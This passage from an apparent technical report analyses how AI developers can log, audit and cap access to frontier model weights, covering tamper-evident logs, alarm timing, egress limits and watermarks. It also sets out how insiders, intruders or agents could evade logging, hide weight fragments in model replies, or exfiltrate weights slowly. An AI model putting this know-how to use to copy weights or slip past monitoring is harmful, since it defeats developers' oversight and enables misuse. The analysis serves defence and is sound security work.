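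It seems reasonable to hold the researcher accountable for what they delegated, and the owner of the agent system accountable for enforcing the limits. The log would then have to include the limits in force that night: which models the agent could read, how much data it could read, where it could write, and when its access expired. If copying the checkpoints was within limits the researcher had set, the researcher should answer for it, even if they didn't foresee it. If the limits came from a default setting, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the default. Holding the researcher responsible under this rule does not show that they intended the read.

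In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and tie them back to human authorization. They also ask how agents could log their intent verifiably. A verifiable log would prove what the agent wrote about its intent, but that explanation could be mistaken or reflect instructions that an attacker planted in a document. The log should therefore also keep the researcher's original instruction and the submitted script.

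Asking the researcher to approve every job would give clearer evidence only if the researcher read the requests. Reading 300 requests at one minute each would take five hours. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people faced with constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability approval was meant to provide. They mention approving a plan of action in advance as one way to reduce the number of requests. For weights, the plan could list the 40 checkpoints and the folder.

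Thiergart and colleagues propose that only tested and signed code should run in the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models, and that nobody should be able to write code interactively there. AI agents would run their research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, away from the weights. Investigators could then trace any program that reads weights to its signer, but if agents write most of the code, the signer may be approving thousands of lines that no person wrote. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

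Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, offers a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which still lists the project as soliciting comments. NIST followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

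Industry has moved somewhat faster. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, in March 2026. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware.

AI developers will have to adapt whatever NIST produces. The concept paper suggests three uses for its demonstration project: office work, security operations, and software development and deployment. None specifically involves an agent that can read a frontier model's weights.

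## Can the log be protected from someone who controls the servers?

Tracing a read to a person only works if nobody has altered the records. Anyone with root access to a server can stop its logging program, edit the log files on its disks and add false records. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated, and adds that some popular malware deletes logs automatically.

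Suppose an intruder gets root on server 412 at 14:00. Anything the server records after that can't be trusted as evidence, because the intruder controls what it writes. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, accept this as a limit on any scheme. The records from before 14:00 can still be protected. Tamper-resistant logging prevents the intruder from changing or deleting them, but it requires storage the intruder can't reach. Tamper-evident logging only lets someone detect the tampering afterward, and it is the most that cryptography alone can provide.

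Neither kind of logging guarantees that the server recorded an event in the first place, so even a perfectly preserved log can be missing the event that matters. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel with seven sets of audit rules. The best set would have recorded an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack, and five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

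Most of the research assumes an outsider who breaks in after the server has begun logging correctly. This assumption fails for an administrator who has had root since the server was installed, because there is no earlier period when the log could be trusted. Records of that administrator's actions must come from machines that somebody else controls, such as the storage system, the key service or the system that approves root access.

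### Sending each record away at once

The simplest protection is to send every record immediately to a log server that other people run. The log server accepts new records but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones. Schneier and Kelsey designed their cryptography for machines without a constant, reliable connection. They thought that a machine with such a connection, which data center servers normally have, should just send its records away.

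Records are still exposed while they wait in the server's memory, a period researchers call the tamper window. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured it on a 12-core desktop. Under heavy load, Linux's audit system took between 1 and 10 seconds to write a record out. The three fastest of the 15 published attacks they considered took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain root and kill the logging program, so an intruder could erase the evidence of the break-in. Their own system, WinSeal, clears its queues much more often and sends records to a remote server over an encrypted connection. Its tamper window was under 5 milliseconds in 90% of measurements, whether the machine was busy or idle.

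A short window matters less for weight reads than for break-ins, because nobody could copy all the weights within even the longest of these windows. At 10 GB per second, a server in the example cluster could read 100 GB in ten seconds, or 5% of the model. But an intruder who already has root can change the logging rules to leave out their own reads before copying, so there would be no records to erase. The server would keep forwarding its other records and any "still working" messages, and the log server would receive nothing unusual. The storage system therefore needs to forward its own record of each read.

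A company could close the window completely for file openings by making each one wait until the log server confirms that it has the record. Ahmad and colleagues reject this for general logging because a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second. But a server in the example cluster opens weight files only about 125 times a day, so if each confirmation took a millisecond, the server would wait an eighth of a second per day. The main drawback is that a log outage would block reads, so the company would need a grace period like the one described earlier.

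### Write-once storage

The log server's administrators could still alter forwarded logs. Write-once media, such as certain tapes and optical discs, physically prevent overwriting. Printing the log on paper also works, and Schneier and Kelsey mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

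Ahmad and colleagues object that someone has to replace write-once drives when they fill up, which is impractical for employees' machines at home. They also note that an administrator who retrieves the records through a compromised operating system has no proof that they came from the drive. Both objections are weaker in a data center, where on-site staff can replace tapes and read them on a separate machine. Records of file openings in the example cluster take up 570 GB a year, so one 18 TB write-once tape would hold more than 30 years of them.

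Some products sold as write-once use ordinary disks and enforce the rule in software, so a person with full privileges and physical access to the disks may be able to get around it. Write-once tape can still go missing or burn. If the company writes a tape every night, the log's administrators have all day to change that day's records before they are copied. The tape also preserves any record that was already false when it was written.

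### Loggers with their own hardware

Hardware can also protect records on the server itself. Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog, which connects a small circuit board to the server by USB. The board accepts new records and won't let the server's operating system change old ones. Before the server starts a program or changes a user's permissions, it waits until all earlier records are on the board. For more frequent events, including file reads, HardLog guarantees only that the record will arrive within 15 milliseconds.

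Gandhi and colleagues considered that too slow, because a simple attack on their own machine overwrote a target in the kernel's memory in about 5 milliseconds. Their system, OmniLog, uses processor features to set aside memory that the operating system can't reach, and records each system call there before the call runs.

| System | Where records go | Time exposed | Average slowdown | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
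| HardLog, Ahmad and colleagues | separate board | up to 15 ms for file reads | 6.3% | common applications, such as web servers and databases |
| OmniLog, Gandhi and colleagues | protected memory, then disk | none | 3.2% (Arm), 3.6% (x86) | eight common applications |
| WinSeal, Mishra and Sekar | remote server | usually under 5 ms | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection | four demanding server workloads, up to about 1.3 million system calls a second |

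These slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own workloads. *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) reports slowdowns of up to 52.6% for copying each record to isolated memory, as OmniLog does. An average over ordinary applications and a worst case under heavy logging could both be right. Neither slowdown would matter at 125 file openings a day.

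Hardware loggers protect only the records the operating system sends them, so an intruder who controls the kernel can stop it from producing any. They also rely on system calls, so they would miss direct transfers between GPUs.

### A hash chain by hand

Making a log tamper-evident requires no special hardware. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, as a checksum does. In a hash chain, the logger calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint.

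A toy version, simple enough to work out on paper, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the number of the file that someone read, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 0, and the log records reads of files 217, 305 and 118.

| File read | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 0 × 37 + 217 = 217 | 217 |
| 305 | 217 × 37 + 305 = 8,334 | 334 |
| 118 | 334 × 37 + 118 = 12,476 | 476 |

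If an intruder changes 305 to 306, the second fingerprint becomes 335 and the third becomes 513. If the intruder deletes the second record, the chain ends in 147. Anyone who knows the chain should end in 476 can detect either change without having kept a copy of the records.

The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so an intruder could quickly find false records that also end in 476. A real function such as SHA-256 produces 32-byte fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different sets of records with the same fingerprint.

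However, an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change and leave a consistent chain that ends in 513. Cutting off the third record also leaves a valid chain, ending in 334. The chain reveals such tampering only if the original final fingerprint, 476, is also stored somewhere the intruder can't reach. Sending the latest fingerprint there every minute would use almost no resources, but the intruder could still rewrite anything newer than the last copy.

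### Destroying old keys

Forward-secure logging stops an intruder from recalculating the chain. Mishra and Sekar credit the idea to Bellare and Yee. It uses a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can calculate without a secret key. In Schneier and Kelsey's version:

1. The server and a separate trusted machine agree on a starting key, A₀.
2. For each record, the server adds a link to the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate a tag for that link.
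3. The server hashes the current key to get the next one, so A₁ = hash(A₀), and then destroys the old key.
4. The trusted machine, which still has A₀, can later regenerate every key and check every tag.

An intruder who takes over the server after record 1,000 finds only the key for record 1,001. Because the hash can't be run backward, the intruder can't compute the earlier keys and so can't produce valid tags for altered versions of the earlier records. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the server also encrypts each record with a key derived in the same way, so the intruder can't read the old records either.

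An intruder who takes over a server may have a short time before its next seal to act and then tamper with the log. Some systems seal records in batches at set intervals, as Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* does for an open-source operating platform. If the interval were 15 minutes, a server could read the whole model four times between seals. The server therefore has to attach the tag to each record as it makes the record.

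The end of the log is the hardest part to protect. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that forward security alone doesn't reveal that someone has removed the last entries. If an intruder deletes records 951 to 1,000, the remaining 950 all have valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey have the server write a closing record when it shuts down a log normally, and an intruder can't forge one at an earlier position. But a server that crashes doesn't write a closing record, so a missing one can mean either a deletion or a crash.

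A more recent remedy combines all the tags into one running total. Zhao and colleagues found that an older system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent records and restore the tag from just before them. Their system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags so that a shortened log fails the check. They acknowledge that no software can stop an intruder from wiping all the records.

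A genuine crash can also make the check fail by destroying tags or records still in memory. Ahmad and colleagues count these false alarms as a serious weakness of tamper-evident systems. At the hardware failure rates used earlier, the example cluster would have 8 to 21 failures a day, so an intruder who wiped the log and then crashed the server would be hard to distinguish from a real failure. If the server had also been forwarding its records, investigators would have everything up to the last few milliseconds before the crash.

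Lost records cause a similar ambiguity, because a gap might be due to an attack or to overload, which made QuickLog2 lose most of its records in the tests described earlier. In several older systems, one missing record also makes all later ones impossible to verify. WinSeal numbers each record and uses that number to choose the record's key, so the remaining records can still be verified. Mishra and Sekar leave the administrator to judge what caused the gap.

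The slowdown also depends heavily on the workload. Mishra and Sekar found that QuickLog2 and KennyLoggings made demanding eight-core workloads run roughly 30 times slower, while the original papers reported slowdowns of around 10% with far fewer events. A company that tags only file openings should see a slowdown closer to the original figures, or well below them.

Forward security is weaker against insiders than these results suggest. An administrator who was present when the server started could have saved A₀ and used it to forge every entry since. The trusted machine's administrators also have A₀, so they could forge entries too, though digital signatures would prevent this, as they do for job requests. Someone also has to run the checks. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) suggests running them on demand, at regular intervals or after a certain number of entries. If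 nobody checks the log until a stolen model turns up, it may already have been broken for a year.

### Proving that one record is in the log

Checking a hash chain is slow for a large log. To confirm that a record from last March is still part of the chain, an auditor needs the data for every later link. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by arranging the fingerprints in a tree.

With eight records, the logger hashes each one, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs to get four new ones, then two, then a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the logger supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of three fingerprints: the one for record 4, the one for records 1 and 2 together, and the one for records 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines them with record 3, one level at a time, and checks that the result matches the root.

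Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. The example cluster produces about 570 million file-opening records a year. That is between 2²⁹ (about 537 million) and 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), so the tree needs 30 levels. A proof therefore contains up to 30 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen record would average about 9 GB.

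*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other machines did the signing, and current processors should be faster. The example cluster averages 18 file openings a second. If every copy of the model restarted at once after a power cut, the prototype would need about 15 minutes to add the resulting 1.6 million records, or two and a half minutes if other machines did the signing.

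An auditor also needs to know that the log has only gained entries since the last check. A consistency proof contains enough fingerprints to rebuild both the old root and the new one, which shows that the old tree is the beginning of the new tree. The auditor can then keep only the new root. Certificate Transparency, the public system for recording the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

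Crosby and Wallach extend the tree in two ways that would help audit access to weights. The first lets an investigator who searches for every read of file 217 verify that the results are complete. The second lets the investigator verify that only records that met an agreed rule, such as being more than 18 months old, were deleted. An administrator with permission to delete old records then couldn't remove a recent one unnoticed.

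The log's administrators could keep two versions of the log, one with the theft and one without, and show them to different auditors. Both trees would produce valid proofs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) includes this attack in its formal model of a dishonest log. Auditors can detect it only by comparing the roots they have received, and Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. The administrators can also tamper with any entry they know nobody will check, without being detected.

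### Who watches the log's administrators?

A company's first defense against its log administrators is to give them no root access to the model servers or the storage system, and to give the people who run those systems no access to the log. An engineer who wanted to copy the model and erase the record would then need an accomplice.

This separation is often less complete than it looks on an organization chart. If the log server is a virtual machine on hardware that the server team manages, the server team controls the log too. If both teams sign in through the same identity system, an administrator of that system could create an account with access to everything. The two teams may also share a software deployment tool, which can install whatever its operators choose on any machine it manages. A log server should have its own hardware, sign-in system and deployment tool, which is extra work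 for a small team.

Dual authorization, which NIST leaves out of its high baseline, should cover the log server's settings as well as its stored records. Otherwise one administrator could keep new records out of the log by changing a filter or letting a certificate expire. Even with this broader coverage, dual authorization gives little protection against two people working together.

Outside witnesses can help even if all the log's administrators are dishonest. A witness is a separate organization that signs each new root of the tree. In *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026), the witness keeps the last root it signed and the number of records in that tree. When the log sends a new root, the witness uses a consistency proof to check that the old tree is the beginning of the new one, confirms that the tree has grown, and signs the new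 root and record count.

If investigators accept only roots that a witness has signed, the administrators can't show different histories to different people unless the witness helps them. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) makes the same point about logs of hardware tests, and notes that the root alone doesn't prevent people from being shown different histories. Collusion would be harder if there were several witnesses and most of them had to sign each root.

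For the example cluster, a witness that signed every minute would receive only a few megabytes of proofs a day. The proofs would reveal the number of records in the log but not their contents, so a developer could use an outside auditor, or even a competitor, as the witness without revealing where its weights are. The administrators could still rewrite the records added since the last signature, about 1,100 at the average rate.

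Witnesses are harder to find for a weight log than for a log of website certificates. Anybody can inspect a public certificate log, and website owners have a good reason to check it for false certificates for their sites. Nobody outside an AI company has the same interest in its private log, so the company would have to recruit and probably pay its witnesses, who would then depend on it to some extent.

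A witness also can't tell when a record was left out of the tree. Certificate Transparency partly addresses this by having the log give whoever submits a certificate a signed promise to add it. In the example cluster, the storage system could require such a promise from the log before releasing each weight file, and an auditor could later ask for an inclusion proof for each promise. If the log's administrators had dropped the 500 records of someone copying the full model, checking a random 1,000 of the day's promises would have only a 27% chance of catching them. Checking all 1.6 million would be better, and at about 1 KB per proof would involve only 1.6 GB of data a day.

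*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* explains that a log can be held accountable only for the parts of a certificate entry that its promise covers. For weights, the promise should cover the requester's identity, the job number and the number of bytes returned, as well as the file name. Since the storage system can count the bytes returned only after the read, it would need to submit a second record when the file closes.

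A storage administrator who reads the disks directly bypasses the logging system, so the log's entries will be correct but won't include that read. The company can catch this only by comparing the log with data the administrator doesn't control, such as the key service's records or the network's byte counts.

### If the cloud provider runs the log

Many developers rent at least some of their computing power, and the provider may also run the storage system and the log. In that case, an engineer with root access to all of the developer's servers normally has no access to the provider's logging system. The developer still has to restrict its own cloud account, because an account administrator may be able to turn the logging off or delete the stored records.

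The log is much harder to protect if the suspect works for the provider, because the people who could read the disks beneath the developer's servers may work alongside the people who keep the log. The developer can ask for every record as it arrives and store copies with a different company. It can also act as a witness by keeping every root that the provider signs. If the provider later presented a signed history that contradicted one of those roots, its signatures on both would be strong evidence in a contract dispute.

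None of this would show that a provider's employee had read a disk without making a record. If another company kept the master key, reading an encrypted disk would require a request recorded in that company's log, but the provider would still control the servers that decrypt the weights. Until confidential computing works across a whole cluster, the developer has to rely on the provider's controls over its staff. The developer can reasonably ask for an outside audit of those controls, including whether the provider logs its administrators' access and who can delete the records.

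## Could an alarm come before the weights are gone?

A well-protected log preserves the evidence of a theft. To prevent the theft, somebody has to act on that evidence while the copy is still leaving. An alarm comes in time only if

write + deliver + analyze + judge + cut off < transfer

The left side contains the times needed to write the audit record, deliver it to the system that analyzes the logs, run the rule that raises an alarm, decide whether the alarm is real, and cut the connection. The first three add up to the detection delay, the time from an action to when a responder knows of it. The right side is the time needed to send the weights out.

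The time available to raise an alarm starts when the thief reads the weights. The company has some time to act before any files leave if the thief first gathers them all on one machine, but almost none if the thief sends each file as it arrives. If the thief controls a server that already has the weights in memory, there may be no new read to record, and the company has to detect the outgoing data instead.

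### How long the transfer takes

The transfer time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The example cluster's weights are 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. The last column is for a copy reduced to 4 bits per parameter, which takes up 500 GB.

| Outbound speed | Full weights, 2 TB | 4-bit copy, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
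| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger, since some of their numbers need more than 4 bits. Going by the size NVIDIA lists for Inkling, a trillion-parameter model would take up about 607 GB, which adds a fifth to the times in the last column. But a data center with 100,000 GPUs probably has much more than 10 Gbit/s of outside capacity. At 100 Gbit/s, copying out the full weights would take under three minutes.

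Thieves can also shrink the weights further. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 reduces quality only slightly and could shorten a theft from months to days. However, the 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the higher figures come from less complete tests.

The company has to add up all the traffic leaving the building, because measuring each server separately can miss a leak spread across many of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. In the example cluster, that would be 200 MB per server, which few volume alarms would pick up.

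An alarm can still help after some of the weights have been stolen. If the company cuts a 10 Gbit/s connection after 20 minutes, the thief has three-quarters of the files and no working model, but may come back for the rest. Brown and colleagues tested a defense that regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen on different dates wouldn't fit together. They found that an attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

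### How long the alarm takes

Cloud providers publish rough figures for how quickly their logs arrive. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service, delivers logs an average of about five minutes after a request, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. CloudTrail in China typically delivers them within 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*. According to Microsoft's *data ingestion time*, logs from Azure's own services take between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, while the software that collects logs from a customer's machines uploads most data in under a minute.

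A company can shorten the delay by forwarding records to its own log server. The longest delay Mishra and Sekar measured for Linux's audit system was about 10 seconds. The table combines these delays with assumed times for the other steps: one minute for an automated rule to run, 15 minutes for an analyst to judge the alarm, and five minutes to cut the connection.

| Step | Own log server | Cloud log | Cloud log, weekly review |
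|---|---|---|---|
| Write and deliver | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Analyze | 1 minute | 1 minute | 3.5 days on average |
| Judge | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cut off | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 21 minutes | 26 minutes | about 3.5 days |

At 10 Gbit/s, the cloud log would trigger an alarm about 40 seconds before the full weights were gone. If log delivery took 15 minutes instead of five, the alarm would come about nine minutes too late. None of the alarms would come in time to stop theft of the 4-bit copy at this speed. At 1 Gbit/s, both automated alarms would come well before the transfer finished.

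Most of the delay in the first two columns is time spent waiting for a person to respond. The 15-minute figure holds only if an analyst is awake, has the authority to act, and isn't busy with false alarms. If the system cut the connection automatically, the first column would fall to little more than a minute. Cutting off a single server does little harm even when the alarm is false, because it interrupts one of the 3,125 running copies, or 0.03% of the service. But a theft spread over thousands of servers would require cutting off the whole data center, which would stop the service for every customer, so most companies would want a person to make that decision.

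The weekly review in the last column would comply with AU-6, which sets no minimum frequency. If a theft is equally likely to start at any point in the week, a review has a 26% chance of falling within a 44-hour transfer and about a 0.3% chance of falling within a 27-minute one. Even then, the reviewer has to recognize the theft immediately. Weekly review might be adequate for investigating a theft, but it is close to useless for preventing one unless something else slows the transfer to many days.

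Industry data suggest that companies often take much longer than a week to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median time an intruder was present before anyone noticed, called dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days, long enough for a connection of just 1.5 Mbit/s to transfer the full 2 TB out.

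These figures don't directly measure how long a weight theft would go unnoticed. Dwell time starts at the break-in, and an intruder may spend weeks looking for the weights before copying anything, so an alarm on weight reads could still come in time. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true median is longer. And the companies Mandiant investigated had presumably not built their monitoring around a single set of huge files.

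Companies tend to respond to a security incident faster than they notice it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors had unauthorized access to Anthropic's models for several weeks until an outsider reported it, and the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights, but a 90-minute response would have been too slow to stop a 4-bit copy of them from leaving at 1 Gbit/s.

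Analysts also have less time to act on a minor alert than they used to. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking in and handing the access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

### Capping how much data can leave

A company can gain more time by slowing the transfer than by speeding up its analysts. It can do this with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that this defense suits weights unusually well because they are much larger than most other data thieves want, such as emails or source code. A low enough cap could protect the weights even from an intruder who controlled every inference server,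 as long as the intruder didn't also control the equipment that enforces the cap.

The cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. The post *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so with a cap alone, stealing the weights would take about one day. These are rough numbers, and one reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of text a day for each data center. A cap of 1 TB a day is 93 Mbit/s. At that rate, the example cluster's full weights would take two days to send out and the 4-bit copy 12 hours, which is long enough for either automated alarm but not for a weekly review.

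A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out every customer, and somebody would notice. A more careful thief would use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If customers need 1 TB a day and the cap is 1.2 TB, the thief can take 200 GB a day and would need ten days to copy the full weights. A company with steady traffic needs less spare capacity, so it can protect its weights better than one whose traffic varies a lot.

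Compressing the text allows a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) compresses text with language models, which do this well because they are good at predicting text. With a model adapted to the topic, it shrank chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size. Equipment on the far side of the capped connection would decompress each reply before it reached the customer. A tenfold reduction would lower the cap to 100 GB a day, and the full weights would then take 20 days to copy out. But this depends on weights being harder to compress than text. If the thief could achieve the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues report, the copy would shrink to 125 GB and take 30 hours.

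*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also tests a much more extreme method. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer, and the large model inside sends out only ten bits, which are its answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the draft. Of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one had got wrong, the small model then corrected 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, it often did about as well when it answered the questions itself. The method gives an idea of how little data a very dangerous model might need to send out, though it isn't ready for commercial use.

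The SL5 draft contains the strictest proposal. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive models in isolated areas called weight enclaves and use hardware to cap the data leaving each one. They want the cap to hold even if nobody detects the theft, so it doesn't depend on the left side of the inequality. They leave each organization to choose a cap that suits its model's size and the attackers it expects.

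A cap of about 5.5 GB a day would make stealing the example cluster's full weights take a year. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the cap would have to be about 340 MB a day. At six bytes a word, that is 57 million words a day, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers but perhaps not for thousands of AI agents.

The cap can be this low because the enclaves serve only the developer's own work, on a network with no outside connections. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. According to the draft, the cap might still make training across several sites infeasible. Transfers above the limit would have to leave on encrypted disks, so the company would need a separate record of every disk.

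Anthropic has implemented a milder form of egress limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data was going, which improved its detection of attacks.

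In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the controls make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the limits, so outsiders can't use them in the inequality. Its protections at this level also don't aim to stop nation-state attackers or insiders who can access systems that process the weights, and these attackers are the most likely to have the patience for a slow theft.

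Egress limits make other controls more useful. For example, Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. A thief with a stolen session could send out the whole example model within that hour at 10 Gbit/s, but only 45 GB, or about 2% of the model, at 100 Mbit/s.

### Thefts too slow to notice

A thief can avoid a volume alarm by sending less data each day. If the company investigates only when outgoing traffic is 5% above its usual 1 TB a day, a thief who sends 40 GB a day would stay under the threshold and could take 2 TB of weights in 50 days.

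Alarms based on weight reads work equally well against slow transfers if the thief takes the files from storage at the start, because the log records the same reads however slowly the data leaves afterward. A weekly review would have seven chances to spot them. But if the intruder is on an inference server that loaded the weights for its normal work, the log contains only a legitimate read, and a slow transfer may set off neither kind of alarm.

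Rinberg and colleagues designed a defense against an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to customers. A language model generates each word partly at random, which leaves room to hide data. A separate server that the intruder doesn't control repeats the calculation with the same random seed and checks whether the model would have produced that reply. Checking takes less computation than generating the reply, because the server can process all the words at once.

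The check isn't perfect, because small rounding differences keep even runs with no hidden data from always matching. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, an intruder could still have hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of replies a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Stealing the example cluster's 2 TB of weights would take more than 400 days, if the method works as well on a model over 30 times larger than the one tested.

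Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft lasting months or years may not matter much, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That seems right if the thief is a competitor who wants to catch up. It is less reassuring if the model can help someone build a weapon, because it will still be able to after better models exist.

Slowing a theft also helps only if the company has a reasonable chance of noticing it each day. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, p, of 0.1%, so a theft that takes T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If intruders faced a constant daily chance of discovery, Kutscher's median of 122 days for espionage would imply a p of about 0.57%, and the overall median of 14 days would imply about 4.8%. The table gives the chance that a thief gets all 2 TB out unnoticed.

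| Length of theft | p = 0.1% | p = 0.57% | p = 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (cap of 1 TB a day) | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |
| 20 days (cap of 100 GB a day) | 98% | 89% | 37% |
| 400 days (cap of 1 TB a day, with replies checked) | 67% | 10% | under 0.1% |

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, even a theft that takes more than a year will probably succeed. At 4.8% a day, lowering the egress cap from 1 TB to 100 GB cuts the thief's chances by more than half. Egress limits and good monitoring therefore work much better together than separately. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude, because it ignores the possibility that a more active thief is easier to notice.

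### If the copy has already left

The company can't recall stolen weights, and deleting one copy doesn't help if the thief has made others. If the thief sent the weights to a rented server, the server's owner might be able to freeze it before the thief moves them elsewhere, but only if the alarm comes within minutes or hours.

An alarm after the theft can still limit the damage. The intruder may still be inside the network, with access to the next model. The company can also warn the people whom the stolen model puts at risk. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, its developer could use its own copy to find those flaws first and tell the maintainers. Every week of warning would help, so an alarm a day after the theft is worth much more than one six months later.

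Companies can't count on an outsider to tell them about a theft. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024, and the rest heard from someone outside. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves because they want to be paid, but someone who has secretly copied a model has good reason to stay silent.

By the time anyone discovers a theft, the records may be gone. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organizations that kept logs for only 90, so they could not tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion had spread. Storing a year's records of file openings in the example cluster would cost only about $140, so an AI developer has little excuse for deleting them after 90 days.

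Forensic watermarks, which are signatures hidden in the weights themselves, could make old records more useful. Brown and colleagues used one that can encode the time and the data center or server where a copy was made. If a stolen model turned up a year later, the watermark could point investigators to server 412 on a particular day, and the audit log could then show which jobs ran there and who had root access. Without the watermark, they might have to search the records of all 12,500 servers.

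Adding the watermark to one layer took 0.1 seconds, so a company could give each running copy a separate watermark when it loads. In the tests, its signature remained fully readable after further training. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

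## What would theft look like in the records?

The alarm times above assume that an automated rule can recognize a theft within a minute. This is hard because a thief reads the same files as everyone else, often through the same accounts. A record of job 8841 reading file 217 looks suspicious only if it conflicts with something else the company knows. The table lists five such conflicts worth checking for.

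| Signal | What to compare the read with | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| No matching job | the scheduler's list of jobs | an engineer repairing a damaged file |
| Identity not on the access list | the list of permitted readers | a new service that nobody added |
| Unexpected server | the servers assigned to the job | a job that moved after a hardware failure |
| More files or bytes than the job needs | the job's declared inputs | a retry after a network error |
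| Any read of a decoy checkpoint | nothing | a backup program |

The second signal deserves the fastest response. If the storage system granted a read to an identity that isn't on the list, either access control has failed or somebody has changed its rules.

### Matching reads to expected loads

Reconciliation compares every weight read with a list of the reads the company expected, much as an accountant matches bank payments to invoices. In the example cluster it could work like this:

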